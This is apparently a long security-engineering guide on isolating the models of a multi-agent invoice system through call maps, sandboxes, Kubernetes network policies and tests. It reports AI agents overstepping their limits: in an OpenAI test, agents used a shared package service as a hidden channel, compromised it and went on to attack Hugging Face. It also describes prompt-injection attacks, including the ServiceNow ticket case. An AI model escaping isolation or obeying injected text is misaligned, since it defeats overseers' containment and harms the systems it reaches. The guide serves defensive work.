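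One experiment sent the same final message by different routes in 120 tasks. None of the 27 comparisons met the researchers' threshold for an effect, which was a difference of at least ten percentage points with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The researchers did not design the test to prove that routes have no effect, but a large effect seems unlikely when the text stays the same.

Results varied more when the agents along the route could rewrite the message. In one approval setting with 30 tasks, changing the route lowered the rate at which false claims led to executed actions by 33.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude. The rate didn't change for Nemotron and rose by 6.7 points for Llama. The routes differed in several ways and the wording also changed, so the experiment doesn't show which route is safest. A designer has more reason to worry about how an intermediate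 model changes a message than about how many models the message passes through.

In the tool-gate experiment, the approvals were invalid, but Nemotron still requested the protected action in 52.1 percent of trials and Llama in 54.2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The tool never carried out the action because its code rejects every invalid approval, so this result does not measure how often real gates contain errors. Without the gate, about half of the Nemotron and Llama trials would have ended in a forbidden action.

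A claim can be false even if its signature is valid. Only Llama qualified for a test of the authority cut. In that test, no false claims led to an action when the attacker had too few signers, but all of them did once the attacker had enough. Telling the models that a message came from a verified source also didn't help them separate true claims from false ones. Claude never acted on the claims and Llama nearly always did, with or without that information. With it, Nemotron stopped acting on true and false claims alike.

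Stricter approval rules may also block legitimate work. With two of three signers, Claude requested the action in only 0.8 percent of cases where the claim was true.

All the tasks were synthetic, so these rates do not show how often deployed systems fail. Llama was the only model in the test of the cut, partly because the entry check excluded models that behaved more cautiously. Zhu and colleagues also tried an experiment across all three boundaries at once, but had to leave it out of their evidence because agents in the middle broke the required message format.

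### How trust zones compare

AWS recommends enforcing zones with both network rules between them and an identity check at each agent. AWS sells the services its guidance names, but the advice applies on any platform.

Zones are easier to maintain than a list of pairs, but too coarse on their own. In the invoice system, the seven calls require traffic from internal to public, public to internal, and internal to privileged. If the company opens those directions for whole zones and permits every call within a zone, 23 of the 30 pairs are open. If it permits every call within a zone but lists the calls between zones individually, 12 are open, five more than the system needs. One of those five lets the document reader call the code writer, so an invoice could cause a program to run without the planner's involvement.

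AWS allows this. An agent's access policy can admit everyone in its zone or only named coordinators, and the second option reproduces the seven calls. The zones are still useful for finding the calls that go upward, which deserve the strictest conditions. These are the calls from the code writer to the database model and from the reviewer to the payment agent.

In Zhu and colleagues' terms, AWS's controls cover message routes and access to tools, but do not count how many independent signers support a claim. An official US standard may eventually cover multi-agent systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists them among its planned sets of controls, but does not yet include a draft for them.

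### Signs of a bad map

A wildcard permission, such as "any internal agent may call the database model", also covers agents that nobody has built yet. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* describes a similar common fault, in which an orchestration system lets anyone in the account start, stop or change any workflow. A new communication path breaks no rule under a wildcard, and the same document warns that teams often fail to monitor for such paths.

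Default settings can have the same effect as a wildcard. *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, 2025) reported that ServiceNow, which makes software for business workflows, by default put agents on the same channel into one team and let them discover one another. AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such software, demonstrated an attack that used these defaults. A user with few rights hid instructions in a support ticket, and an administrator had a ticket-sorting agent read it. That agent called a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's own. Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, and the attack worked even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

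ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. The AI Agent Index classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident. AppOmni recommends a separate team for each task, so an agent that reads tickets can't call one that edits records.

Cycles are another bad sign. If the database model could call the planner, a request could return to the model that started it and set off the same work again. Without cycles, a designer can list the models so that each one calls only models later in the list. For the invoice system, one such order is planner, code writer, reviewer, database model, payment agent, document reader, and no chain is longer than two calls. A map of *n* models without cycles has at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls. For six models the limit is 15, so the map with 23 calls must contain cycles.

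The designer should also look for any single model that connects two zones. Zones can't work together without some connection. In the invoice system, the planner connects the public zone to the internal one, and the reviewer connects the internal zone to the privileged one. The danger is greatest when one model makes both connections. Suppose the company merges the document reader and the reviewer to save money. The map shrinks from seven calls to six, but a sentence in an invoice is then one message away from the payment agent instead of three.

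## Separating the models and the services they share

The seven permitted calls restrict the models only if the models have no other way to reach one another. If the code writer and the payment agent run on the same machine, a program that the code writer runs might break out of its container and read the payment agent's memory. Two models could also leave messages for each other on a shared disk. Neither route involves a call, so the broker has nothing to check. Stronger boundaries around each model make a break-out harder, but the shared disk needs a different safeguard because the models may have good reasons to use it.

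### What a namespace separates

A Kubernetes cluster consists of nodes, the machines that run programs, and a control plane, the software that stores the cluster's settings and assigns programs to nodes. Programs run in pods, which are groups of one or more containers on the same node. Dividing a cluster by namespace adds the least overhead. A namespace is a named part of the cluster to which an operator can attach permissions, quotas and network rules.

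Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, a guide to sharing a cluster among several teams or customers, compares namespaces to folders because objects in different namespaces can have the same name, as files in different folders can. More importantly for security, many policies apply to a single namespace. An operator can confine a service account, the identity a program uses with the control plane, to one namespace. Operators commonly give every workload its own namespace, even if one team runs them all, so the invoice system would have six.

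Permission to change the cluster's settings needs the tightest control, because a program that has it can switch off every other protection. None of the six models needs this permission. The code writer does need a fresh machine for each job, but ordinary code that the model can't access can start those machines.

A namespace exists in the control plane's records and does not isolate running programs. By default, Kubernetes (2021) does not guarantee strict isolation between pods on the same node. Pods from different namespaces may share a node and therefore its kernel, the part of the operating system that manages memory, files and devices. Each pod can look up the names of services in all namespaces, and can connect to every other pod until an operator adds a network policy. Storage volumes also belong to the whole cluster. Placing six models in separate namespaces with default settings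 therefore leaves all 30 routes between them open. Namespaces use almost no computing power, but operators can find them difficult to configure.

### A separate kernel for each workload

Programs make system calls to the kernel to open files, send data or start other programs. All ordinary containers on a node share the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, notes that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. An operator can forbid some system calls, but one set of rules rarely suits every program in a shared cluster.

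gVisor, a sandbox that Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. Its developers explain in gVisor's *Security Model* that this second kernel carries out each system call in its own code and passes none straight to the host. It can itself make only a small set of calls to the host. An attacker inside the container would normally have to exploit a bug in gVisor, and then another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still reach.

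Programs that mostly calculate slow down little or not at all under gVisor, according to its *Production guide*, while those that use files or the network heavily slow down more. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts the overhead at about 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent for reading files in sequence. A model's reply takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the overhead of a new connection adds at most 1 percent to that time. Compatibility may cause more trouble. Some tools for building software depend on fine details of system calls, and *Sandlock* (2026) lists them among the programs that gVisor supports poorly.

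A micro virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate it from the host. A program that gains full control inside a microVM still has to break through that boundary to reach the host. *Tide* (2026) reports that hosted agent platforms now give each agent its own microVM because a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between customers on the same host.

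*GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's documentation for sandboxes in its hosted version of Kubernetes, reports that a microVM takes one to two seconds to start, compared with less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor. Each pod also needs an extra quarter of a processor and 130 MiB of memory. Six models, each in its own pod, would therefore need an extra 1.5 processors and 780 MiB, which is less than an ordinary laptop has. Other microVM software starts faster. *Tracekit Box* reports a start time in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, a microVM program with few simulated devices.

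Start time matters most when jobs are short. *Sandlock* argues against heavy isolation using the example of a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. A start of one to two seconds would take 20 to 40 times as long as the program. *Sandlock* restricts such programs with features that Linux already has and aims for a start below 10 milliseconds, but the programs still use the host's kernel. The microVM is the better choice for invoices because the company needs one start per odd file and already waits several seconds for the models' replies.

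Engineers disagree about whether a microVM is safer than gVisor. *Tracekit Box* treats hardware virtualization as the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. gVisor's developers argue that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system safer, because the software that supports a virtual machine on the host can also contain exploitable bugs. Both groups are defending their own designs. For the code writer, compatibility can decide the choice, because nobody can predict which programs it will run, and a microVM's complete Linux kernel will run more of them than gVisor will.

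The designer also has to decide what else goes into the microVM. On the platforms that *Tide* describes, it contains the loop that runs the agent, along with the agent's tools and files, so a generated program runs in the same microVM as any credential the loop holds. In *Tracekit Box*, as in Avlasov and Hughberg's design, a proxy outside the microVM adds the credential only to requests for approved addresses.

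### Separate machines, clusters and accounts

A sandbox mainly protects the host from the program inside it. The payment agent runs no untrusted code, but another program on its node might, so the agent needs protection from that program. gVisor's developers list payment processing among the workloads worth sandboxing, but a program in another container that takes over the node's kernel can tamper with everything on the node, including the sandboxes. The payment agent is therefore safer on a node without risky programs.

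Kubernetes' security guidance recommends running pods with different levels of trust on separate nodes. An attacker who escapes from a container can then directly reach only the containers and storage volumes on that node. Separate nodes may also be easier to set up than sandboxes, and they cause fewer compatibility problems. But a payment agent that makes a few transfers an hour leaves most of its node idle. The nodes still share a control plane. Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which carries out the control plane's instructions, and a skilled attacker could use the kubelet's permissions to move to other nodes.

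A separate cluster removes that link, but the company then has to maintain two clusters. Google Cloud lists easier management and less fragmented capacity among the advantages of a single cluster. An operator can also give each party a virtual control plane, which is a private copy of the control programs on top of shared nodes. This suits customers who each want to administer what looks like a whole cluster. It would add little to the invoice system, because its models have no reason to use the control plane.

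Two clusters may still belong to one cloud account, and someone who steals the account administrator's credential can then change both. Putting one cluster in a second account with its own administrators prevents this and also limits the damage from the over-broad workflow permissions that AWS warned about.

### Sharing graphics processors

An agent's loop is an ordinary program and doesn't need a graphics processor (GPU). The language model runs on a GPU, either in the company's own inference server or at an outside provider. GPUs are expensive, so a company that runs its own models will want several models to share one.

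With time-sharing, workloads take turns on the GPU, while NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs them at the same time. In both cases, only software keeps the workloads apart, according to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*. For this reason, Google Cloud advises against time-sharing for sandboxed pods.

Some GPUs can instead be divided in hardware into up to seven partitions, according to Google Cloud. NVIDIA gives each partition its own path through memory and cache, so a busy workload does not slow the others. But a model that outgrows its partition cannot use idle memory in another, so that memory is wasted.

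Sandboxes offer less protection for workloads that use GPUs. gVisor supports some GPUs but does not guard against every flaw in NVIDIA's driver, and Google's microVMs do not support GPUs. The code writer's programs should therefore run in a microVM, and the language model that writes them should run on a separate inference server.

### A level for each of the six models

Each model gets its own namespace. Each trust zone has its own nodes, so a program that escapes isolation in the public zone is not on the same node as the reviewer.

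| Model | Boundary beyond the namespace | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | gVisor, on nodes for the public zone | Strangers' files may exploit bugs in the software that decodes them |
| Code writer | A new microVM for each job, on nodes for the public zone | It runs programs that no person has reviewed |
| Planner | Ordinary container, on nodes for the internal zone | It assigns work and runs no outside code |
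| Database model | Ordinary container, on nodes for the internal zone | It only reads the database and runs no outside code |
| Reviewer | Ordinary container, on nodes for the internal zone | It receives invoice data in a fixed form and runs no outside code |
| Payment agent | Its own cluster in its own cloud account | It moves money, so a break-in elsewhere must not reach it |

The code writer's isolation level matches the advice in AWS's *Tenant Isolation*, which recommends strict network policies and either a microVM or a user-space kernel such as gVisor wherever tenants run untrusted code. A company that can't maintain a second cluster should at least give the payment agent its own node.

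The company could also sandbox all six models, so that it doesn't have to decide which ones are risky. gVisor's developers advise against sandboxing everything because of the overhead, but overhead matters less for a system that handles a few hundred invoices a day than for a busy website. A sandbox still wouldn't stop the sentence in grey type, because it reaches the planner as ordinary text.

### How isolated programs still pass messages

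A sandbox does not protect the services it allows a program to use. Google Cloud warns that databases, storage drivers and other services outside the sandbox each need their own protection, since an attacker can try to break out through them. Even without a breakout, two sandboxed programs can exchange messages if one can write to a service and the other can read what it wrote. An unplanned channel is a shared resource that carries messages although nobody built it to do so.

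Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that belongs to someone else. The customer wants the program's results but does not want it to pass the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- Storage channels use something that the system keeps. The program writes a file, perhaps a temporary one, and its owner reads it.
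- Legitimate channels carry something that the program has to send anyway. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, which can conceal a small amount of the customer's data.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. A program can vary the load it puts on the machine, and another program can notice the change in speed.

The invoice system has all of these. The models may share a disk, the document reader has to send account numbers to the planner, and one model's replies may slow down when another is busy.

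Lampson's strictest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. He called this impractical, because a program can hardly do anything without calling the operating system. His transitivity rule is more useful, and requires that any program a confined program calls be either trustworthy or confined too. Suppose the code writer has no internet access but may use a package mirror, a local server that fetches software libraries from the internet on request. Unless the company can trust the mirror to resist misuse, the code writer is indirectly connected to the internet.

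Lampson proposed masking legitimate and covert channels, which means the customer determines what the confined program puts into them. Where this is impractical, the customer can limit how much the channel carries. If the document reader reports its status with one of eight permitted words, each report carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A German account number in international form has 18 freely chosen digits, or about 60 bits, so leaking one would take 20 such reports, whereas a single free-text comment could contain the whole number.

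Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. He thought that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably, so it makes sense for designers to start with storage channels.

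### What models leave behind in shared services

| Shared service | What one model may leave there | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Files or traces of its requests | Install the packages in advance, or allow only reading and hide other users' activity |
| Cache of earlier results | An answer that another model later receives | A separate cache for each model |
| Memory store, in which agents keep notes between jobs | Notes that steer a later job | A separate store for each model and task, or none |
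| File share | Documents | A folder for each permitted transfer, with one writer |
| Log store | Text inside log entries | Let models add entries but not read them |
| Prompt cache | Evidence that it has sent a certain text | A separate cache for each model |

A memory store can let one attack affect later jobs. If the document reader is allowed to save notes, a sentence in Monday's invoice can change how it reads Tuesday's. The invoice system doesn't need a memory store, because each invoice is a separate job and the supplier records are already in the database.

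A prompt cache stores an inference server's work on earlier inputs so that the server can more quickly process new inputs that begin the same way. If workloads share a cache, a program that measures reply times may be able to tell whether another workload recently sent a particular text. Separate caches prevent this but give up some of the speed. Sandboxes started from the same container image can have a similar problem because they may share the image's files on the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how this sharing exposes them to timing attacks.

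A file share can also contradict the call map. If the document reader puts an unreadable invoice in a folder for the code writer to convert, it has in effect sent the code writer a task, which the map forbids. Instead, the mail server should save the original where both models can read it but neither can change it. The code writer then needs one folder where it can leave the converted file for the document reader. The cluster should delete volumes that are no longer in use so that their contents don't pass to a workload in another namespace.

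### The package service that connected OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent ran in an isolated environment, but many needed software packages, which OpenAI supplied through a shared package service that the agents accessed with a common credential. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had begun exchanging messages through the service in May. In early July, after agents had also compromised the service, OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and restricted what agents could request. Testing resumed on July 7. A day later, agents were again exchanging messages through a package service.

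For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days. They counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents fully from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As METR understands it, the package service's developers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. The service was what Lampson calls a storage channel, which designers can close with little effort once they know about it.

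These agents were unusual because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full ability to attack software, and many of them had tasks that could not be solved. A document reader is less likely to look for such a channel on its own. But an attacker could put instructions to do so in an invoice, and a credential shared by all six models would let the reader follow them.

OpenAI's planned remedies are based on the assumption that any one workload, service or machine may be compromised. High-risk or untrusted code from a model must now run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which restricts the code's access to the host. In the invoice system, this sandbox is the code writer's microVM.

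Two independent layers of network isolation surround these workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. A program that takes over its sandbox may also be able to change the sandbox's network rules, but the cluster's rules would still restrict it as long as nothing inside the sandbox can change them. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The invoice company can also use two layers, with one set of rules for the microVM and a firewall outside it that only a different administrator can change.

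OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still reach. High-risk workloads may not have direct or indirect access to the internet, an application of Lampson's transitivity rule. For certain tasks, they may use a service that provides saved copies of internet content.

For the code writer, the simplest equivalent is to have no package mirror. An operator installs approved packages in the microVM's image beforehand, and a program that needs another package fails until a person adds it. If this happens too often, the company can run a mirror that holds only approved packages and accepts no changes from the models. Separate credentials for each model would help an operator trace misuse and cut off one model, but they would not be enough alone, because the messages at OpenAI resumed after it withdrew the shared credential.

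There is little evidence yet on how well these remedies work. OpenAI describes several as still in progress, and METR did not examine them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's plan also includes monitoring the agents' reasoning and changing how it trains them.

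### Testing whether one workload can read what another wrote

A designer can look for storage channels with a simple test. One workload writes a random marker to a shared service, in every place its credential allows. Another workload then searches the service for that marker with its own credential, including in listings and error messages. As with calls, each direction counts separately. For *n* workloads and *s* services, the number of directed checks is

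*n*(*n* − 1) × *s*.

Suppose the invoice company has a package mirror, a file share, a log store and an inference server with a prompt cache. Six workloads and four services then need 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 checks, and removing a service would eliminate 30 of them. The marker should turn up in only one check, where the code writer leaves a file for the document reader. The checks also cover services that a model should be unable to reach, such as the file share in the payment agent's case, because the test should catch a wrong setting there.

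If several jobs of the same model run at once, the designer should also test whether one job can read what another wrote. Many of the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies of the same model. In the invoice system, one supplier's invoice should not be able to influence another's. Testing this once for each model and service adds 24 checks, for a total of 144. A script can run them all, and should rerun them after every update to a service or its permissions.

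A script uses each service as its developers intended, so it will miss flaws that only an attacker would find. OpenAI is developing automated tests that use its own models to search for these flaws.

The marker test finds only what a workload can read, so timing also needs a different check. To check for a shared prompt cache, the tester has one model send a long text, then has a second model send the same text and a new one of equal length. The tester repeats this many times with different texts. If the second model consistently gets a faster reply to the text the first one sent, the two share a cache.

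## Closing every network route except the permitted ones

The broker can check only the calls that reach it. Models in separate namespaces can still connect to each other directly until an operator adds network policies, which specify which pods may open connections to which others. A few of these policies can leave each model connected only to the broker.

### How a network policy works

A policy belongs to one namespace and selects pods there by their labels, short name-value pairs such as "role: db". An empty selector selects every pod in the namespace. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* distinguishes ingress, the connections a pod receives, from egress, the connections it opens. A pod is unrestricted in each direction until a policy selects it for that direction. After that, the only connections it can have in that direction are those that some policy lists.

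Kubernetes network policies deny traffic by default only for pods that a policy has selected. Google Cloud omits this condition in its guide to multi-agent networks, where it writes that the policies deny all traffic unless an operator permits it. Elsewhere, Google Cloud describes the network inside its clusters as open by default.

Policies can't conflict, because each one can only add permitted connections. If one policy allows a pod to reach the broker and another allows it to reach a name server, the pod can reach both, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. But an operator can't correct a policy that allows too much by adding a stricter one; they have to find the original and edit or delete it.

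A connection between two pods is allowed only if the egress rules of the pod that opens it and the ingress rules of the pod that receives it both allow it. Replies on an allowed connection pass automatically.

Kubernetes stores network policies, but the network plugin, the software that connects the pods, has to enforce them. If the plugin can't do this, Kubernetes still accepts a policy, but the policy has no effect. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, the company's clusters used Flannel by default through Kubernetes version 1.29, and Flannel does not support network policies. Clusters from version 1.30 on use Cilium, which does.

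### Four steps for the invoice system

Five of the six models share a cluster with the broker, which has its own namespace. The sixth, the payment agent, runs in a separate cluster and needs different rules. If the broker also relays the agents' requests to their language models and tools, every model needs a route to the broker, including those that aren't allowed to call another model.

1. Deny everything. In each namespace, the operator creates a policy that selects all pods, covers both directions and lists no permitted connections.
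2. Allow name lookup. The first step also blocks DNS, the service that translates a name such as the broker's into a network address. A second policy lets the pods reach the cluster's DNS service on port 53.
3. Allow each model to reach the broker, and nothing else.
4. Allow each model to receive connections from the broker, and from nothing else.

The broker's own namespace needs matching rules, since both ends must permit each connection. For the document reader, the policy for step 3 looks like this:

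```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: reach-broker
  namespace: document-reader
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: broker
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: broker
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8443
```

| Lines | Meaning |
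|---|---|
| `apiVersion`, `kind` | This is a network policy, in version 1 of the format |
| `metadata`, `name`, `namespace` | The policy is called "reach-broker" and applies in the document reader's namespace |
| `spec`, `podSelector: {}` | The rules follow, and they cover every pod in that namespace |
| `policyTypes`, `Egress` | The policy restricts connections that these pods open |
| `egress`, `to` | The list of permitted destinations starts here |
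| `namespaceSelector` and its label | The destination must be in the namespace called "broker"; Kubernetes sets this label itself, and nobody can change it |
| Second `podSelector` and its label | The destination pod must also have the label "app: broker" |
| `ports`, `protocol`, `port` | The connection must use TCP, the usual protocol for such calls, and port 8443, where this broker listens |

This policy closes all other outgoing connections even without step 1, because it selects the pods for egress. The deny-all policy is still worth having because, if somebody deletes the broker rule by mistake, the document reader loses its connection instead of gaining access to the whole cluster.

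In the code writer's namespace, the first selector should match only the pod that runs the agent's loop. The microVMs that run the agent's programs then have no permitted connections.

The operator should create the policies before starting the models. If a pod starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, it may run unprotected for a while, and Kubernetes has no way to check exactly when processing is complete.

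### Why the models cannot go around the broker

A direct call between models gets through only if the network rules at both ends are wrong. Suppose text in an invoice leads the document reader to open a connection to the reviewer. The connection fails because the reader's egress rules allow connections only to the name service and the broker. Even if an operator mistakenly opened those rules to the whole cluster, the connection would fail because the reviewer accepts connections only from the broker.

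However, the policies don't send calls to the broker. As of version 1.36, Kubernetes network policies cannot force internal traffic through a common gateway. A call addressed to the reviewer fails, so developers have to configure each agent to address the broker. If they forget one, they'll notice the failed call, which is better than a call that works and leaves no record.

The company may later let the reviewer query the database model directly to save time. The operator then adds two policies, one for the reviewer's egress and one for the database model's ingress. The database model can reply but still can't open a connection to the reviewer. The broker no longer checks or records these queries, so the database model needs its own checks and log, as with any authenticated direct call.

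To close the link again, the operator deletes both policies and restarts the two pods. The restart matters because not every plugin cuts open connections when a policy changes.

### What address-and-port rules cannot see

Ramhit and Khvastunov (2026), writing for the Kubernetes software vendor Mirantis, explain in *Agents, MCP, and Kubernetes, Part 3* that a check on connections covers only a stream of bytes between two endpoints. It doesn't show which tool an agent is calling, with what parameters, or what prompt led to the call. They therefore add a gateway above the network rules to read the messages, and a request has to pass both.

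In the invoice system, the network rules can't distinguish the following:

- **The task.** The reviewer's connection looks the same whether it orders payment of an approved invoice or of one that nobody has approved.
- **The model named in a request.** Every call goes to the broker's address, so a request from the document reader for the payment agent looks like any other. As far as the network is concerned, all 30 pairs remain open through the broker, which has to reduce them to the seven permitted calls.
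- **The content.** The sentence in grey type passes along any permitted connection.
- **Indirect routes.** Two models that can both reach a file share can exchange messages through it.

The name service is an indirect route of this last kind, and step 2 opens it deliberately. A program in the document reader's pod could put a supplier's account number in an invented name under a domain the attacker owns, then look up that name. An ordinary DNS service would forward the query, including the account number, to the attacker's name server. Since the models need to look up only the broker's name, the operator can give them a DNS service that answers internal names and forwards nothing.

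In Kubernetes, a deny-all network policy is guaranteed to block TCP, UDP and SCTP traffic. Whether it also blocks other protocols, such as the ICMP used by the "ping" command, depends on the network plugin.

### Connections that leave the cluster

Some traffic has to leave the cluster, such as any requests the broker forwards to an outside provider of language models. An egress gateway is a proxy that all such traffic passes through on its way out, so the operator can apply rules and keep logs in one place.

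Istio's *Egress Gateways* shows why an egress gateway needs network policies. Istio is a service mesh, which puts a small proxy beside each workload to handle its connections. The proxies send outgoing traffic to the gateway, but Istio can't stop a program that bypasses its proxy. In the demonstration, a pod without a proxy fetches a page from a news site. The operator then adds a policy that permits connections only to DNS, Istio's control programs and the gateway, and the same request times out. The request succeeds again once the pod has a proxy that directs its traffic to the gateway.

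Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* recommends adding a firewall outside the cluster. GKE is Google's hosted version of Kubernetes. The gateway runs on its own nodes, and the firewall lets only those nodes connect to the internet. Operators must keep all other pods off these nodes, because a pod there could connect to the internet without going through the gateway.

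If a workload encrypts its own request to an outside site, the gateway can pass the request on but can't apply rules based on its contents or on which workload sent it. Google Cloud recommends that the workload instead send the request unencrypted to the proxy beside it. The proxy encrypts the request for the gateway, which checks it and opens a new encrypted connection to the site.

Operators would often prefer to permit a domain name, since the addresses behind it change. According to Kubernetes, standard network policies can't select domain names, but some platforms add this feature. *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* describes Google Cloud's version, in which the cluster looks up the name's addresses and permits them, so the rule still applies to addresses and ports.

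Many domains share IP addresses, so a rule that permits one of Google's APIs also permits others at the same addresses. If a bank's site is behind a content delivery network, which serves many customers' sites from shared machines, a rule for the bank may also allow traffic to an attacker's site hosted there. The rule also leaves DNS lookups open for every domain. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* states that its domain rules have all the limitations of its address rules, although Cilium can separately restrict which names a pod may look up. A gateway that reads the host name in the request is stricter because it can block one site and allow another at the same address.

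### Private networking between accounts and clouds

The broker's egress policy in the main cluster can't select pods in the payment agent's cluster by label, so it has to permit an address instead. A firewall in the payment agent's account admits connections only from the broker's address. But load balancers and other network equipment may replace the sender's address on the way, and the firewall would then check the wrong one, so the payment agent needs separate proof of which program is calling.

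In Google Cloud's multi-agent design, an orchestrator (the root agent) uses A2A to delegate work to subagents in Google Cloud, in the customer's own data center or in another cloud. The agents reach their tools through MCP. The customer can keep these calls off the public internet by routing them over a private network, with dedicated lines or encrypted tunnels between sites.

A private route does not restrict who may use it. Google Cloud therefore recommends firewall rules that deny outgoing traffic by default. The firewall checks rules in numerical order, so rules that allow specific traffic have low numbers, such as 100 to 1,000, and a rule that denies everything else has the highest possible number, 2,147,483,647.

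The design also has network administrators control routes and firewalls in one project, while developers deploy agents in other projects and have no permission to change those routes or firewalls. An agent that obtained a developer's credentials therefore could not open a new route.

Two details of Google Cloud's design could let calls bypass a broker. The design adds a web proxy that controls traffic to the internet, but agents learn the proxy's address from settings called environment variables, which a program can ignore. Google Cloud's sample settings also exempt all the usual private address ranges, so direct calls between models at private addresses would never reach the proxy. The firewall has to block those routes.

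Agents on two of Google's managed platforms, Agent Runtime and Cloud Run, can call one another over Google's infrastructure without entering the customer's private network. These calls bypass the customer's network firewall, so the designer has to restrict them through the permissions attached to each agent's identity. Agent Runtime also has internet access by default, but connecting it to the customer's network through Google's private interface turns off direct access.

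### Common faults and how they show

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin ignores policies | All direct connections inside the cluster succeed, although Kubernetes lists the policies | Install a plugin that enforces them |
| A workload uses its node's network | One pod can reach models that its labels should not let it reach | Forbid this setting except for the cluster's own system programs |
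| The cloud metadata address is open | A request from a model's pod returns information about the node | Block the address, or use a filter that withholds the node's credentials |
| A label is too broad | Some pairs connect that nobody meant to open | Select namespaces by the fixed label that contains their name |
| Workloads can edit policies | The tests pass at first and fail later, without any change by an operator | Remove the permission and add a cluster-wide rule that denies the connection |

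A host-network pod uses its node's address instead of its own. Most plugins can't distinguish its traffic from the node's, so they don't apply pod rules to it. Kubernetes also always allows traffic between a pod and the node it runs on, so a host-network pod can reach any model on the same node.

Cloud providers give a machine information about itself through the metadata address, 169.254.169.254. Tenable's *5.4.1 Ensure the GKE Metadata Server is Enabled* warns that this information can include the node's kubelet credentials. Pods on GKE can read them by default. A deny-all policy should block the address, but a later rule that permits the whole internet allows access again unless it excludes the address.

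dylanmtaylor (2025) tests the policy in *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* by requesting the metadata service's address from inside a pod, with a five-second limit. A timeout means that the policy works. On GKE, a reply does not always mean that the policy has failed, because a filter on each node intercepts workloads' requests for credentials, according to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*. When that filter is on, the tester should check whether the reply contains the node's own credentials.

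A single extra character can make a policy select too many pods. In the document reader's policy, the namespace and the pod label form one condition, but a dash before the second `podSelector` would split them into two. The reader could then reach every pod in the broker's namespace and any pod in its own namespace with the label `app: broker`. The command `kubectl describe` shows how Kubernetes has interpreted a policy.

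Editable policies are the most serious of these faults because adding one policy is enough to open a route at that end. The newer ClusterNetworkPolicy addresses this. Cluster administrators write it for all namespaces at once, and unlike an ordinary policy, it can deny traffic. According to Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies*, the cluster checks rules in the "Admin" tier before any namespace's own policies and applies the first rule that matches. In the invoice system, one such rule could deny every connection from one model's namespace to another's. A direct link between the reviewer and the database model would then also need an exception ahead of that rule.

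Cluster-wide network policy is not yet mature. Seetharaman (2026) announced the June release in *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, listing three projects that had implemented the feature and plans for a beta version around the KubeCon North America conference. The release also renamed the action that permits traffic, so operators should expect to rewrite rules. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview* that Google added the feature to GKE as a preview in August. Operators should keep ordinary policies in place underneath the cluster-wide ones.

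### Testing all 30 pairs

The operator first runs the test in a copy of the system without policies or firewalls, where all 30 direct connections should succeed. Without this step, a later failure could just mean that the receiving model was switched off. The operator then adds the rules and runs the whole plan.

| Connection | Number | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Each model to each other model | 30 | Fails |
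| Each model to the broker | 6 | Succeeds |
| The broker to each model | 6 | Succeeds |
| An unrestricted test pod to each model | 6 | Fails |
| Each model to an unrestricted test service | 6 | Fails |
| Each model to the metadata address | 6 | Times out, or returns no node credentials |

A script can try all 60 connections in a few minutes. Of the 30 pairs, 20 are inside the main cluster and test its network policies. The other 10 involve the payment agent and also test the firewall between the two accounts.

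Each direct route is closed at both ends, so the two rows with unrestricted partners test each end separately. If the document reader fails to connect to the reviewer, at least one end is blocking the connection, but the other may have been open for months. The unrestricted test pod has no egress rules, so only the receiving model's side can block its connections. When a model tries to reach the unrestricted test service, which accepts every connection, only the sending model's side can block the attempt.

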